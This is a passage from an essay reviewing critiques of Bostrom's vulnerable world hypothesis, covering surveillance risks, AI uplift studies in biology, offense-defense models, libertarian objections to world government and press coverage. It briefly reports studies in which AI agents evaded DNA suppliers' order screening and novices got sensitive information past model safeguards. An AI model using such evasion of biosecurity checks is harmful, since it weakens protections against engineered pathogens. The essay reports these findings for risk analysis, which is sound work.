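Bostrom says he will say "almost nothing" about the downsides, partly because they are already well known, but he later lists quite a few. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people guarded and bland. A world government could end useful competition between states, drift away from the public interest, or fall to a faction that never allowed anyone to try an alternative. In a note, he adds that rulers with robot workers and an AI police force might be able to kill much of their own population without fearing revolt or economic collapse. He also lists benefits unrelated to black balls, such as less crime, fewer wars and more trust between strangers.

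Bostrom's paper introduces a neglected consideration, so it is reasonable for him to leave the overall weighing of reasons to others. Philosophers often examine one reason at a time, and he says repeatedly that he is doing so. His claim that the downsides are well known is less convincing, because nobody has lived under a worldwide system that can monitor the inside of every home.

The omission also matters because the potential losses are so large. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 billion people is an expected loss of 120 million lives. Ordinary worries about privacy look small beside that, but a permanent global tyranny would not, so the result depends largely on the risk of tyranny, the harm Bostrom examines least.

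While Bostrom argues only that there is a reason for universal surveillance, he can reasonably postpone comparing the chance of a black ball with the chance that somebody will misuse the system. Postponing the comparison is much harder once he discusses building the system in advance, because anyone deciding whether to build it has to weigh the two risks.

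## Is the world in fact vulnerable, and would surveillance protect it?

Anyone comparing the danger of a black ball with the danger of a surveillance state needs some idea of how likely a black ball is. Bostrom gave no estimate, and his main examples are imaginary. The obvious real evidence is the record of how much harm individuals and small groups have done.

### Has one person become more dangerous?

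Hanson asked whether the world is vulnerable in a November 2018 post on *Overcoming Bias*, after reading Bostrom's working paper. He accepted that the paper doesn't claim it is. But many people in the technology industry were then warning that guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

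He later added two remarks in support. One came from Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Kelly gives his reasons in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*. Weapons experts told him that one attacker could kill several hundred people, whether with old methods such as fire and poison or new ones such as drones. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 150 people each. Kelly thinks killing thousands takes many helpers, and that a plot meets more resistance the more people it needs. If each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, a group of ten stays secret about 60% of the time, and a group of a hundred less than 1% of the time.

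The other remark came from Sandberg, who had plotted the military historian Trevor Dupuy's Theoretical Lethality Index, an estimate of how many people a weapon could kill in an hour under ideal conditions. The index climbs faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Someone with $10,000 can buy several rifles but can't buy a ten-thousandth of a bomb. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

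This evidence is informal, and Kelly's averages don't account for theft. He divides the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the 130,000 people who worked on the bomb and gets roughly one death per worker, but a terrorist who stole a finished bomb would not need 130,000 accomplices. A reader of Hanson's post similarly objected to Sandberg's index because thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The reader probably exaggerated in claiming that the Soviet collapse left many nuclear weapons completely unguarded, but the point about cost holds.

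The flat record of harm done by individuals is evidence against the claim that the world is becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball would cause a sudden break from the trend. In the easy nukes story, that harm would have stayed flat until the first city was destroyed.

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", and that it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. If the chance of each is between 0.1% and 10%, either could be a hundred times as likely as the other. He thought policymakers had handled extreme nanotechnology scenarios badly, and preferred to improve governance generally. This objection to using the hypothesis as a guide to policy has less force against Bostrom's partial measures, such as screening laboratory staff, which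 make sense for ordinary dangers too.

### What does AI add to a novice?

Kelly has since updated his essay to discuss AI, which might replace the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would need. He answers that society could use the same AI to catch the villain. Biology is a good test of the worry, because a germ copies itself, so its maker doesn't need a factory.

The best evidence on physical skill comes from a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) of summer 2025, with safety filters off. Nobody taught them the techniques. The three core tasks were growing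 human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

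The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

If about one novice in fifteen could do this work with a search engine and no AI, lack of skill excludes fewer people than one might hope. But the trial supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some steps, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the facilities and supplies, carry out the full steps and combine them, all in secret and with a far more dangerous organism.

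AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The models often did better still on their own. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the laboratory trial, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

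Robots may narrow the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what it can do in a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments, programming laboratory robots, and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory tests, a robot running one model's scripts assembled DNA correctly. These results weaken one of Bostrom's modest proposals, which is to limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers, because monitoring offers less protection if software can disguise an order.

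Evidence on newer models is thinner. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used Beam or a rival company's model to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, its results were not statistically significant, and Reflection's own laboratory trials were at an early stage. None of these studies found a black ball, but they make it harder to assume that large teams will always be necessary, which is the part of Kelly's argument that the flat record depends on.

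### Does defence catch up?

Kelly expects defenders to use AI as well as attackers do. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), written at FHI, offers a way to think about this by examining what happens when both sides spend more.

Suppose a program contains ten unknown flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it, and each side finds flaws at random. If both find the same number, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

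| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they rarely find the same flaws, but later helps the defender, who eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern for invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an invader can exploit, but a large one can cover the whole front. In their general model, defence wins in the long run if the defender can cover every point of attack and a covered point is safe, though it might also win under other conditions.

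Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors miss and get in one another's way, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing arsenals to keep favouring the attacker. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, then on average two missiles get through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave germs and terrorism to future work, although those are the cases closest to Bostrom's easy-to-use weapons. Covering every point of attack against germs would mean protecting nearly everybody from every germ someone might design, and nobody knows whether that will become affordable.

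If defence eventually won, the vulnerability would be temporary, but the vulnerable world hypothesis would still be true if devastation was extremely likely before then.

Later work makes the software case less comforting. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that growing investment helps defenders only if they invest, and many organisations with old systems don't. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this point to states, and also reports the view of Britain's cyber security agency that defenders will succeed if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the attacker's AI also weakens the defender's AI. The more a defender relies on AI, the more the attacker can weaken, so an early advantage for defence can shrink as defensive spending grows.

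The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. It also warns that defensive research can help attackers, though it treats much of the question as open.

States armed against each other pose a different problem. According to a model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, war is more likely but shorter and cheaper. But in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, even a short war would be devastating.

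### Is faster progress the better protection?

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that if defences can work, the best policy might be to invent them sooner. It points out that one technology can change the risk of another, and calls inventions that reduce such risks antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could make an engineered germ harmless, and people who lived far apart would have less to fear from nuclear weapons that were easy to make.

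Suppose an urn holds ten balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, there is a four in nine chance that the two come out together, and the black ball comes out before the antidote only 28% of the time. Maxwell concludes that it is safer for many people to invent quickly and at once than for a few to invent slowly. A government that slows research might also hold back the antidote. He argues that if it banned a cheap way of enriching uranium, companies that make nuclear fuel would obey but North Korea would not.

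The argument depends on every black ball having an antidote. Maxwell thinks this is almost certain because there are so many harmless inventions, perhaps 500 million for each dangerous one. But most harmless inventions do nothing to stop a germ, so their number is irrelevant. His own figures also show that faster invention is dangerous. Humanity's survival so far would be unsurprising if each batch of 100,000 inventions had a 99.993% chance of being safe. At the present rate of growth, he expects about three billion inventions a year by 2200. If the risk per invention stayed the same and no antidotes helped, humanity would have only about a 12% chance of surviving one such year.

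One commenter objected that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. In the earlier example, a weapon brought a 1% risk every month, so waiting two years for a defence meant a total risk of about 21%. If research takes one of those years and production the other, doubling the speed of research alone cuts the risk only to about 17%. Maxwell replied that an antidote has to be cheap enough to counter the danger when both appear together. His reasoning works with that definition, but it becomes harder to believe that every danger has an antidote.

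Another commenter, Zach, made the more basic point that if masks or vaccines are enough to stop a germ, it isn't the kind of black ball for which Bostrom thought mass surveillance necessary. Antidotes therefore bear on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, but they don't show that surveillance would be useless if it were.

Maxwell's separate case against a global surveillance state would matter even if black balls existed. He argues that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15% of humanity. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of the world's population. He expects a global state to crush dissent, suppress inventions that threaten its position and seek terrible weapons for itself. He also doubts that it would solve coordination problems just because it could. Almost every government subsidises farming at a loss to its own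 public, although all of them have the power to stop.

A commenter replied that unusually strong surveillance might be needed only during a dangerous period. Maxwell answered that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back. Another commenter thought that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no reason to kill dissenters, because they could not threaten it, but if so, nobody could remove that government either.

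### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Bostrom treated the apocalyptic residual as a small share of people whom the authorities must find. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom written for the same journal, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of these people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually moves towards totalitarianism, radicalises more people, and so seems to justify more surveillance. He wants governments to make preventing totalitarianism a priority in its own right and to spend more on deradicalisation.

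He offers no data on the size of the effect, and a novel can't provide any. The novel is also mixed evidence, since Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism. The size of the effect matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 8,000 potential attackers and almost perfect police, the chance that at least one got through was about 55%. If the system itself doubled the number of attackers, the chance would rise to about 80%. That would still be much better than having no police against a germ that one person could release.

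A weaker system could do more harm than good. If it stopped only 40% of attackers but doubled their number, more attacks would succeed than without it.

Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which parts of a car tend to fail. He thinks Bostrom relied too heavily on the image of a random draw, though Bostrom allowed for clues about an invention's danger. Ćirković notes that Szilard drew inspiration from H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel *The World Set Free* predicted nuclear war nineteen years before Szilard's walk. Mapping would not require cameras in people's homes, but a detailed map would also help anyone looking for a black ball to use.

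Ćirković calls his proposals additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that an unlucky world might still need something like the High-tech Panopticon. His argument is strongest against building the Panopticon early and leaving it on standby, because such a system could frighten and anger people for decades without catching anyone.

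## Why do libertarian economists object to singletons and centralized prevention?

Ćirković wanted governments to guard against totalitarianism as well as black balls. Several libertarian scholars, most of them at George Mason University, doubt that a world authority could be trusted with so much power. They accept that catastrophes can happen, but they think a single world government would itself be a catastrophic risk, because nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

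### What ended the totalitarian states

Bostrom and Ćirković asked one of these scholars, the economist Bryan Caplan, to write a chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, for their *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan blames the Soviet Union for the deaths of about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany for 25 million and Maoist China for 65 million. All three governments wanted to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants, and he thinks only mass terror could have made people even try to change. Yet none of them stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

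He rejects the common explanation that totalitarian regimes ended because their systems didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and the trouble began under their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and demoralised the party by admitting that Stalin had been a tyrant. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao could have had killed, moved China towards a market economy. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up.

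Caplan argues that such parties kept choosing reformers because their leaders could see freer countries. Senior officials were especially likely to travel, and they found that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. So a totalitarian state has to choose between keeping its future leaders loyal and keeping up with its rivals.

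Because a world totalitarian government would have no rivals, it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind, and its officials would have no better country to compare it with.

New technology might also make successors more reliable. Caplan imagines brain scans or genetic tests that keep sceptics out of the party, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that keeps one dictator alive indefinitely. Better surveillance worries him much less. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and a camera doesn't reveal what a silent official thinks. On this view, the freedom tags in Bostrom's Panopticon would be less dangerous than the world authority that made every country use them. This may understate the danger of the tags, since one that recorded officials' private conversations would catch sceptics who confide in their friends.

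A totalitarian singleton might also be bad at noticing the dangers that had justified it. People in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan concedes that the same regimes can be very effective against a danger they do take seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly.

Bostrom objected in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it became later. Bostrom also thought a country might subjugate the others after a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. If Caplan is wrong, Bostrom's objection becomes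 much stronger, because refusing to build a democratic world government would not prevent an undemocratic one.

Two readers argued about the same point when Caplan previewed the chapter on Econlib in 2005. Herb Kahler thought that a world government was coming anyway, and that a planned federation would be safer than an empire that grew by accident. He added that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to blame. This is not very reassuring, because despots have often blamed enemies at home instead. The other reader, James, asked what would make officials obey a constitution when their subjects had nowhere else to go.

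### Where the 5 per cent comes from

Caplan estimated the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He also estimated this chance under several conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
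| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last figure is 250 times the one above it, so his estimate depends mostly on whether the world unites. He gave some reasons it might. The European Union had brought old enemies perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and other regions might copy it and eventually merge. An environmental agency strong enough to enforce a global treaty would end up running much of its members' economic policy. But he noted that countries had recently been splitting up, and since he wrote, Britain has left the European Union.

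Caplan's figures don't fit together very well. His overall estimate of 5% implies that he put the chance of a single country below 20%, since 0.20 × 0.25 already equals 5%. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. Perhaps he imagined a federation whose members would still count as countries, but then the 25% figure doesn't cover the kind of world government he considered most likely.

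The historical evidence is also thin. Caplan describes the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point, and nobody has observed a world government. He admits that his answer involves guesswork but defends giving numbers because they show what would change a person's mind. The 5% is therefore best read as a summary of his argument about rivals and successors, not as independent evidence for it.

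Caplan's figures can still help show when unification might be worth the risk. He accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He estimates that moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny over a thousand years. If that tyranny is as bad as extinction, unification has to remove at least as much extinction risk over the same period, or about 2.8% a century. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that the total chance of existential disaster was at least 25%. Even if all of that risk fell within the thousand years and a world government removed it, the reduction would roughly equal the added risk of tyranny.

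The comparison changes if the outcomes aren't equally bad. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but his 5% estimate includes governments that last only a thousand years, after which people might recover.

Caplan advises suspicion of anyone who says that a grave danger requires great sacrifices. Governments that waged "total war" on poverty often starved their people, he argues, while many countries that did nothing grew rich. He asks those who want the world to unite against disaster to consider "the possibility that unification itself is the greater threat." 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good and has no libertarian programme, accepts part of this argument. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that monitor dangerous technology, though it doesn't think this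 particularly likely. Caplan himself wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own chapter, and that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

### Could a world government choose to die?

Robin Hanson, who had asked for data showing that individuals were becoming more dangerous, worries that a world government could end civilization even if nobody seized it. In a 2018 post on *Overcoming Bias*, he imagined a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns to suicide. To reach the age of 83, that person needs about a thousand safe months. A civilization would need far more to last trillions of years. If one government could end everything and its mood changed once a year, the risk each year would have to be below one in 1.4 trillion for civilization to have an even chance of lasting a trillion years.

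One commenter tried a less demanding example, in which the suicidal mood has to last a year. He gave the world government the suicide rate of an ordinary person, 13.42 per 100,000 a year. The chance of survival after t years is then:

(1 − 0.0001342)ᵗ

This gives humanity about a 98.7% chance of surviving a century and a 26% chance of surviving ten thousand years. If the risk never falls, it is very likely to destroy humanity eventually, even though nobody would notice it in a lifetime.

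That condition matters. If the risk in the first century were the same but halved in every later century, the chance of suicide would stay below 2.7% forever. Another commenter argued that a government's mood doesn't jump at random between extremes. For example, a new mood must last about four years before it controls the US Congress, and other forces push back in the meantime. There is also little reason to think that governments kill themselves as often as people do. As a third reader pointed out, no suicidal cult has ever come close to taking over a country. The nearest example in the discussion was the Xhosa people of southern Africa, who slaughtered their cattle in the 1850s because of a prophecy. Many starved, but a minority had refused to take part.

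Some readers thought Hanson's argument applied better to the present world. The United States and Russia already have enormous nuclear arsenals, and a world government could disarm them.

| Arrangement | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One government able to kill everybody | 98.7% | 26% |
| Two rival governments, each able to kill everybody | 97.4% | 7% |
| Ten distant settlements, each able to kill only itself | Almost 100% | 95% |

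The last row gives the chance that at least one settlement survives. Two rivals do worse than one government because either can kill everyone, and the table leaves out wars that neither wanted. So the arithmetic supports Hanson only if rivals can't reach one another, or at least can't kill everyone. One commenter reported that Hanson doesn't think several governments can kill everyone today. If that is his view, he can consistently prefer the present world, although the case for it weakens as weapons improve.

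A commenter on Hanson's side pointed out that a war can do a lot of damage, but killing everybody would take detailed monitoring and control. A world government would also keep weapons to enforce its orders. If it had built Bostrom's Panopticon to find every potential attacker, it could also find every survivor.

The ten settlements also show why Hanson feared that a world government would forbid people to colonise space. He had argued earlier that the fastest colonists eventually get too far away for anyone to threaten or reward them. A government that wanted to stay supreme would therefore have a reason to stop them from leaving, and humanity would remain in the first row.

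### A competent government with the wrong goal

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that he has long thought a world government likely in the end, because people are so eager to decide their future together. He feared that it might lead to suicide, ban colonisation, or decay. Neighbours can overtake or replace a decaying country, but a world government has no neighbours. He didn't consider these risks urgent, because governments seem to get less competent as they grow, and today's kinds probably couldn't hold the world together for long.

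More recently, Hanson has worried that someone will solve this problem, perhaps with "futarchy", a form of government he invented in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, governments will become better at running things and will therefore run more of them, which could lead to a world government.

The outcome would then depend on the goal. Hanson thinks a large regional futarchy might get people to the stars if it had a long-term goal that a collapsing civilization couldn't meet. But voters might instead tell a world futarchy to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep everyone content. It could be very good at stopping rivals from arising while the population comfortably shrank to nothing. This could happen without a tyrant, so Caplan's history of totalitarian states would be little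 help in predicting it.

Hanson says in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that he isn't an "axiomatic libertarian". He has wanted less government mainly because he believes coordination problems are less severe, and existing governments worse at solving them, than other people think. He also values competition between societies because it weeds out harmful customs. When competition weakens, he expects cultures to drift into dysfunction.

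Hanson predicts that better government will make some places decline faster and others flourish, and that this variety will be good in the long run, though the transition could be painful. This optimism depends on there being many places, because a single world futarchy would have only one goal, and no successful neighbour could take over if that goal was wrong. Still, Hanson comes quite close to Bostrom here, since Bostrom also said that the value of a singleton depends on which singleton it is. Hanson is more worried that people will pick a goal that sounds harmless.

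### Nowhere else to go

The legal scholar Ilya Somin supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and dislikes nationalism. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that these views are why he opposes world government. He thinks moving to a better-governed country, which he calls "foot voting", gives a person more real choice than voting in an election. One ballot almost never changes the result, so most voters sensibly learn very little about politics. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has good reason to find out the facts, because the decision will change their life.

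A world government would leave emigrants with nowhere to go, and countries would no longer compete for workers and investment. Somin thinks it would also make ignorance worse, because Americans know little about the problems of Africans or Chinese people, and vice versa. A federal constitution might preserve some variety, but he points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises.

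Somin acknowledges that a world government could make it easier to move by abolishing the border controls that now trap people in badly run countries. People whom no rich country will admit have much less opportunity to leave today than his argument suggests. Somin would rather persuade existing states to open their borders, which carries far less risk if they agree.

Somin illustrates the risk of dictatorship with a democratic world government that has a 1% chance of collapsing into one each year. He says this adds up to 37% over a century, but 37% is the chance that democracy survives (0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of dictatorship is about 63%, rising to 87% over two centuries. The correction strengthens his argument but also shows how high a risk his example assumes. Somin guesses that global totalitarianism is far less than 50% likely within a century or two of a world government forming. Both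 can be true only if most of those dictatorships stop short of totalitarianism, or if the real annual risk is much lower than 1%.

He also argues that the danger of nuclear war is a reason to oppose a world government rather than support one. He thinks governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 largely because they fear retaliation, and a world government with the only arsenal would have no retaliation to fear. It could destroy one rebellious city as a warning to others.

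But states already have the means of mass killing, and rival states have often failed to restrain them. Somin mentions that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used weapons of mass destruction on their own people, and most of the victims in Caplan's chapter were killed by their own governments. As Caplan claims, rival states helped to end those regimes, but they did much less to prevent the killing.

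Somin proposes agreements among the major powers as an alternative. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gases, and each is so large that the whole agreement would fail if it cheated, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing. This works for problems that depend on everyone's combined contributions, including Bostrom's "worse global warming". It doesn't work for a germ that one person could release anywhere, because one careless country could endanger all five powers however careful they were. Somin allows that world government might be the only solution to some grave danger, but wants people to be much more sceptical of such claims.

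### Preparing without a centre

Stephen Davies, a historian at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, considers what to do instead in the institute's *Apocalypse Next* (2024). He thinks that policymakers misunderstand the probabilities, that some global catastrophes are bound to happen eventually, and that Covid-19 was a warning. He compares the risk to a long-odds bet with an infinite or nearly infinite loss, which no sensible person would take without insurance.

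Davies wants governments, markets, families and individuals to share responsibility for preparing for disasters. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed how people can manage shared resources through voluntary cooperation. Since nobody can predict which disaster will come, he thinks it is better for many groups to try different precautions and copy the ones that work. He distrusts global government and megaprojects because he considers them inflexible, and he blames inflexibility for failures in Britain's National Health Service during the pandemic. Above all, he wants systems that "fail well", meaning they adapt and limit the damage when something goes wrong.

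Treating the loss as infinite creates a problem for Davies's argument, because it would justify any precaution that makes the loss even slightly less likely, including Bostrom's surveillance system, whatever finite harm that precaution did. Davies can avoid this conclusion only if central control could also cause a nearly infinite loss, as Caplan claims totalitarianism could.

The other difficulty is who will pay. A calculation in Caplan's Econlib post shows the problem, though he made it for a different purpose. He valued a life at $10 million and supposed that each of seven billion people faced a one-in-a-million risk of dying in some disaster. The expected loss is $70 billion, so research with a one-in-a-million chance of removing the risk is worth $70,000. But each person's share of that benefit is a thousandth of a cent. Nobody will pay for the research just to protect themselves, and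 everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

Commercial insurance can't cover a global catastrophe, because an insurer pays claims with premiums from the many customers who had no loss that year. After such a catastrophe, all its customers would claim at once, and the insurer might no longer exist.

Davies concedes much of this. He accepts that markets do not price such risks correctly, proposes reforms to make institutions care more about the distant future, and expects governments to do part of the work. Tom Clougherty, executive director of the Institute of Economic Affairs, said when the book came out that doing nothing about such risks would be a "scandalous abdication of responsibility", though he added that this didn't justify doing just anything. A national government can fund vaccine research or grain stores through taxes, and other countries can copy it, so market failure is a much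 better argument for public spending than for a world state. Market failure justifies something stronger when one country's neglect is enough to kill people everywhere, because a single failure among the varied local experiments Davies favors could then do the same.

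## How did the press, the public and liberal critics respond to the vulnerable world paper?

Hanson and Davies wrote for readers who already follow such debates, but most other people who heard of Bostrom's paper learned about it from journalists. His argument is easy to distort, because leaving out one clause turns "if there is a black ball, we would need surveillance" into "we need surveillance".

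### The working paper in 2018

One of the first responses was *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its writer admitted not having time to read the whole paper, and copied out its headings, its conclusion and some definitions, including the formal definition of the hypothesis.

The paper reached a much wider audience on 19 November 2018, when Vox published *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* (Piper, 2018). Piper explained that humanity may have survived its inventions by luck, and discussed halting technology or setting up a global surveillance state as possible responses. She acknowledged the difficulties of both and concluded that the risks need careful thought, which is fair to the paper. She also quoted Hanson, who had published his doubts three days earlier.

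The title makes a stronger claim than the paper does. "Likelier than ever" asserts a trend, and Hanson's main complaint was the lack of data for such a trend. Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists.

Other outlets reported less of the argument. Wikipedia's entry on the hypothesis lists an Analytics India Magazine article from that December headlined "AI Doomsday Can Be Avoided If We Establish 'World Government': Nick Bostrom". AI is one of many examples in the paper, and Bostrom never promised that a world government would avert disaster.

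### On stage in Vancouver

Bostrom discussed the paper with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at its Vancouver conference on 17 April 2019. When Bostrom said that preventive policing would mean monitoring everybody all the time, Anderson said that mass surveillance was not a very popular term. Bostrom described a necklace with cameras pointing in every direction, and suggested calling it a "freedom tag" to "make it go down better". The audience laughed, and he added at once that the idea had "huge problems and risks". The subtitling site Amara has the full transcript.

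Bostrom later returned to the point without being asked. He said that both mass surveillance and global governance carried "massive risks", and that he was "just pointing out that if we are lucky" they might be the only ways to survive a black ball. He probably meant that we would be lucky if any remedy worked, since no policing could save people from a physics accident that destroyed the planet. Out of context, the remark can sound as if he thought we would be lucky to live under surveillance.

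Anderson sometimes drew stronger political conclusions than Bostrom did. He suggested that people had centralised power throughout history whenever new dangers appeared, so they would eventually have to do it again. Bostrom agreed that political units had grown, but stressed the downsides. When Anderson said that pursuing technology at full speed was no longer an option, Bostrom disagreed, calling it a very tempting option that might work but would leave the world exposed. Asked whether our world is vulnerable, Bostrom said "It's hard to say", because the urn might also hold golden balls that protect against black ones, and he didn't know which would come out first.

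Anderson also asked whether the Earth would have been stable enough for life to evolve if nuclear explosions were easy to set off. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance. Anderson also disliked the urn metaphor because it makes the future look settled. Bostrom accepted a weak form of technological determinism, noting that no society is likely to have both flint axes and jet planes, but said that people still choose how to use a technology.

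Anderson and Bostrom agreed on one practical measure, controlling synthetic biology. Anderson wanted strict international rules for it, and Bostrom repeated the paper's proposal to concentrate DNA synthesis, this time suggesting four or five places worldwide.

### What the reports kept

The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) appeared the day before the conversation, so it describes only the paper. The headline is wrong because the paper doesn't predict that a black ball will appear, and two of its main dangers, a nuclear first strike and runaway pollution, require no villain. The article also lists Bostrom's four possible routes to safety and says that "all we need to do" is follow every one of them. But Bostrom thought the first two could give only limited help, and which of the others a world needs depends on the danger. The article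 does note that Bostrom "isn't endorsing the view as correct", and it quotes a passage in which he supports more surveillance only if it is truly necessary.

Futurism was less careful two days after the talk. It reported that the paper argues mass surveillance "will be necessary" and that Bostrom suggests we "lean into" it, omitting the condition from both claims. The article did end with his remark about huge downsides, so an attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction.

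Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, contacted Bostrom for its article *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The article says that he argued in favour of mass surveillance, then quotes his reply that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He told Cherwell that a general ability to protect civilization would require very effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of solving the worst coordination problems. His account summarizes the paper accurately and contradicts the article's opening.

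Cherwell also made a mistake that matters more to a liberal reader. It said the monitoring centres look for signs of a "black ball" idea, but in the paper the software looks for people preparing an attack. A government looking for dangerous ideas would have to police thought and speech, which goes further than the already frightening prospect of it watching for bomb-making.

Some of the exaggeration came from TED, which wrote in its summary of *How civilization could destroy itself* that humanity "is on its way" to creating a black ball, a stronger claim than Bostrom made in the talk. Oxford's humanities division presented the paper more cautiously, asking whether there is a level of technology at which civilization is destroyed by default.

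### The Aeon essay and the public

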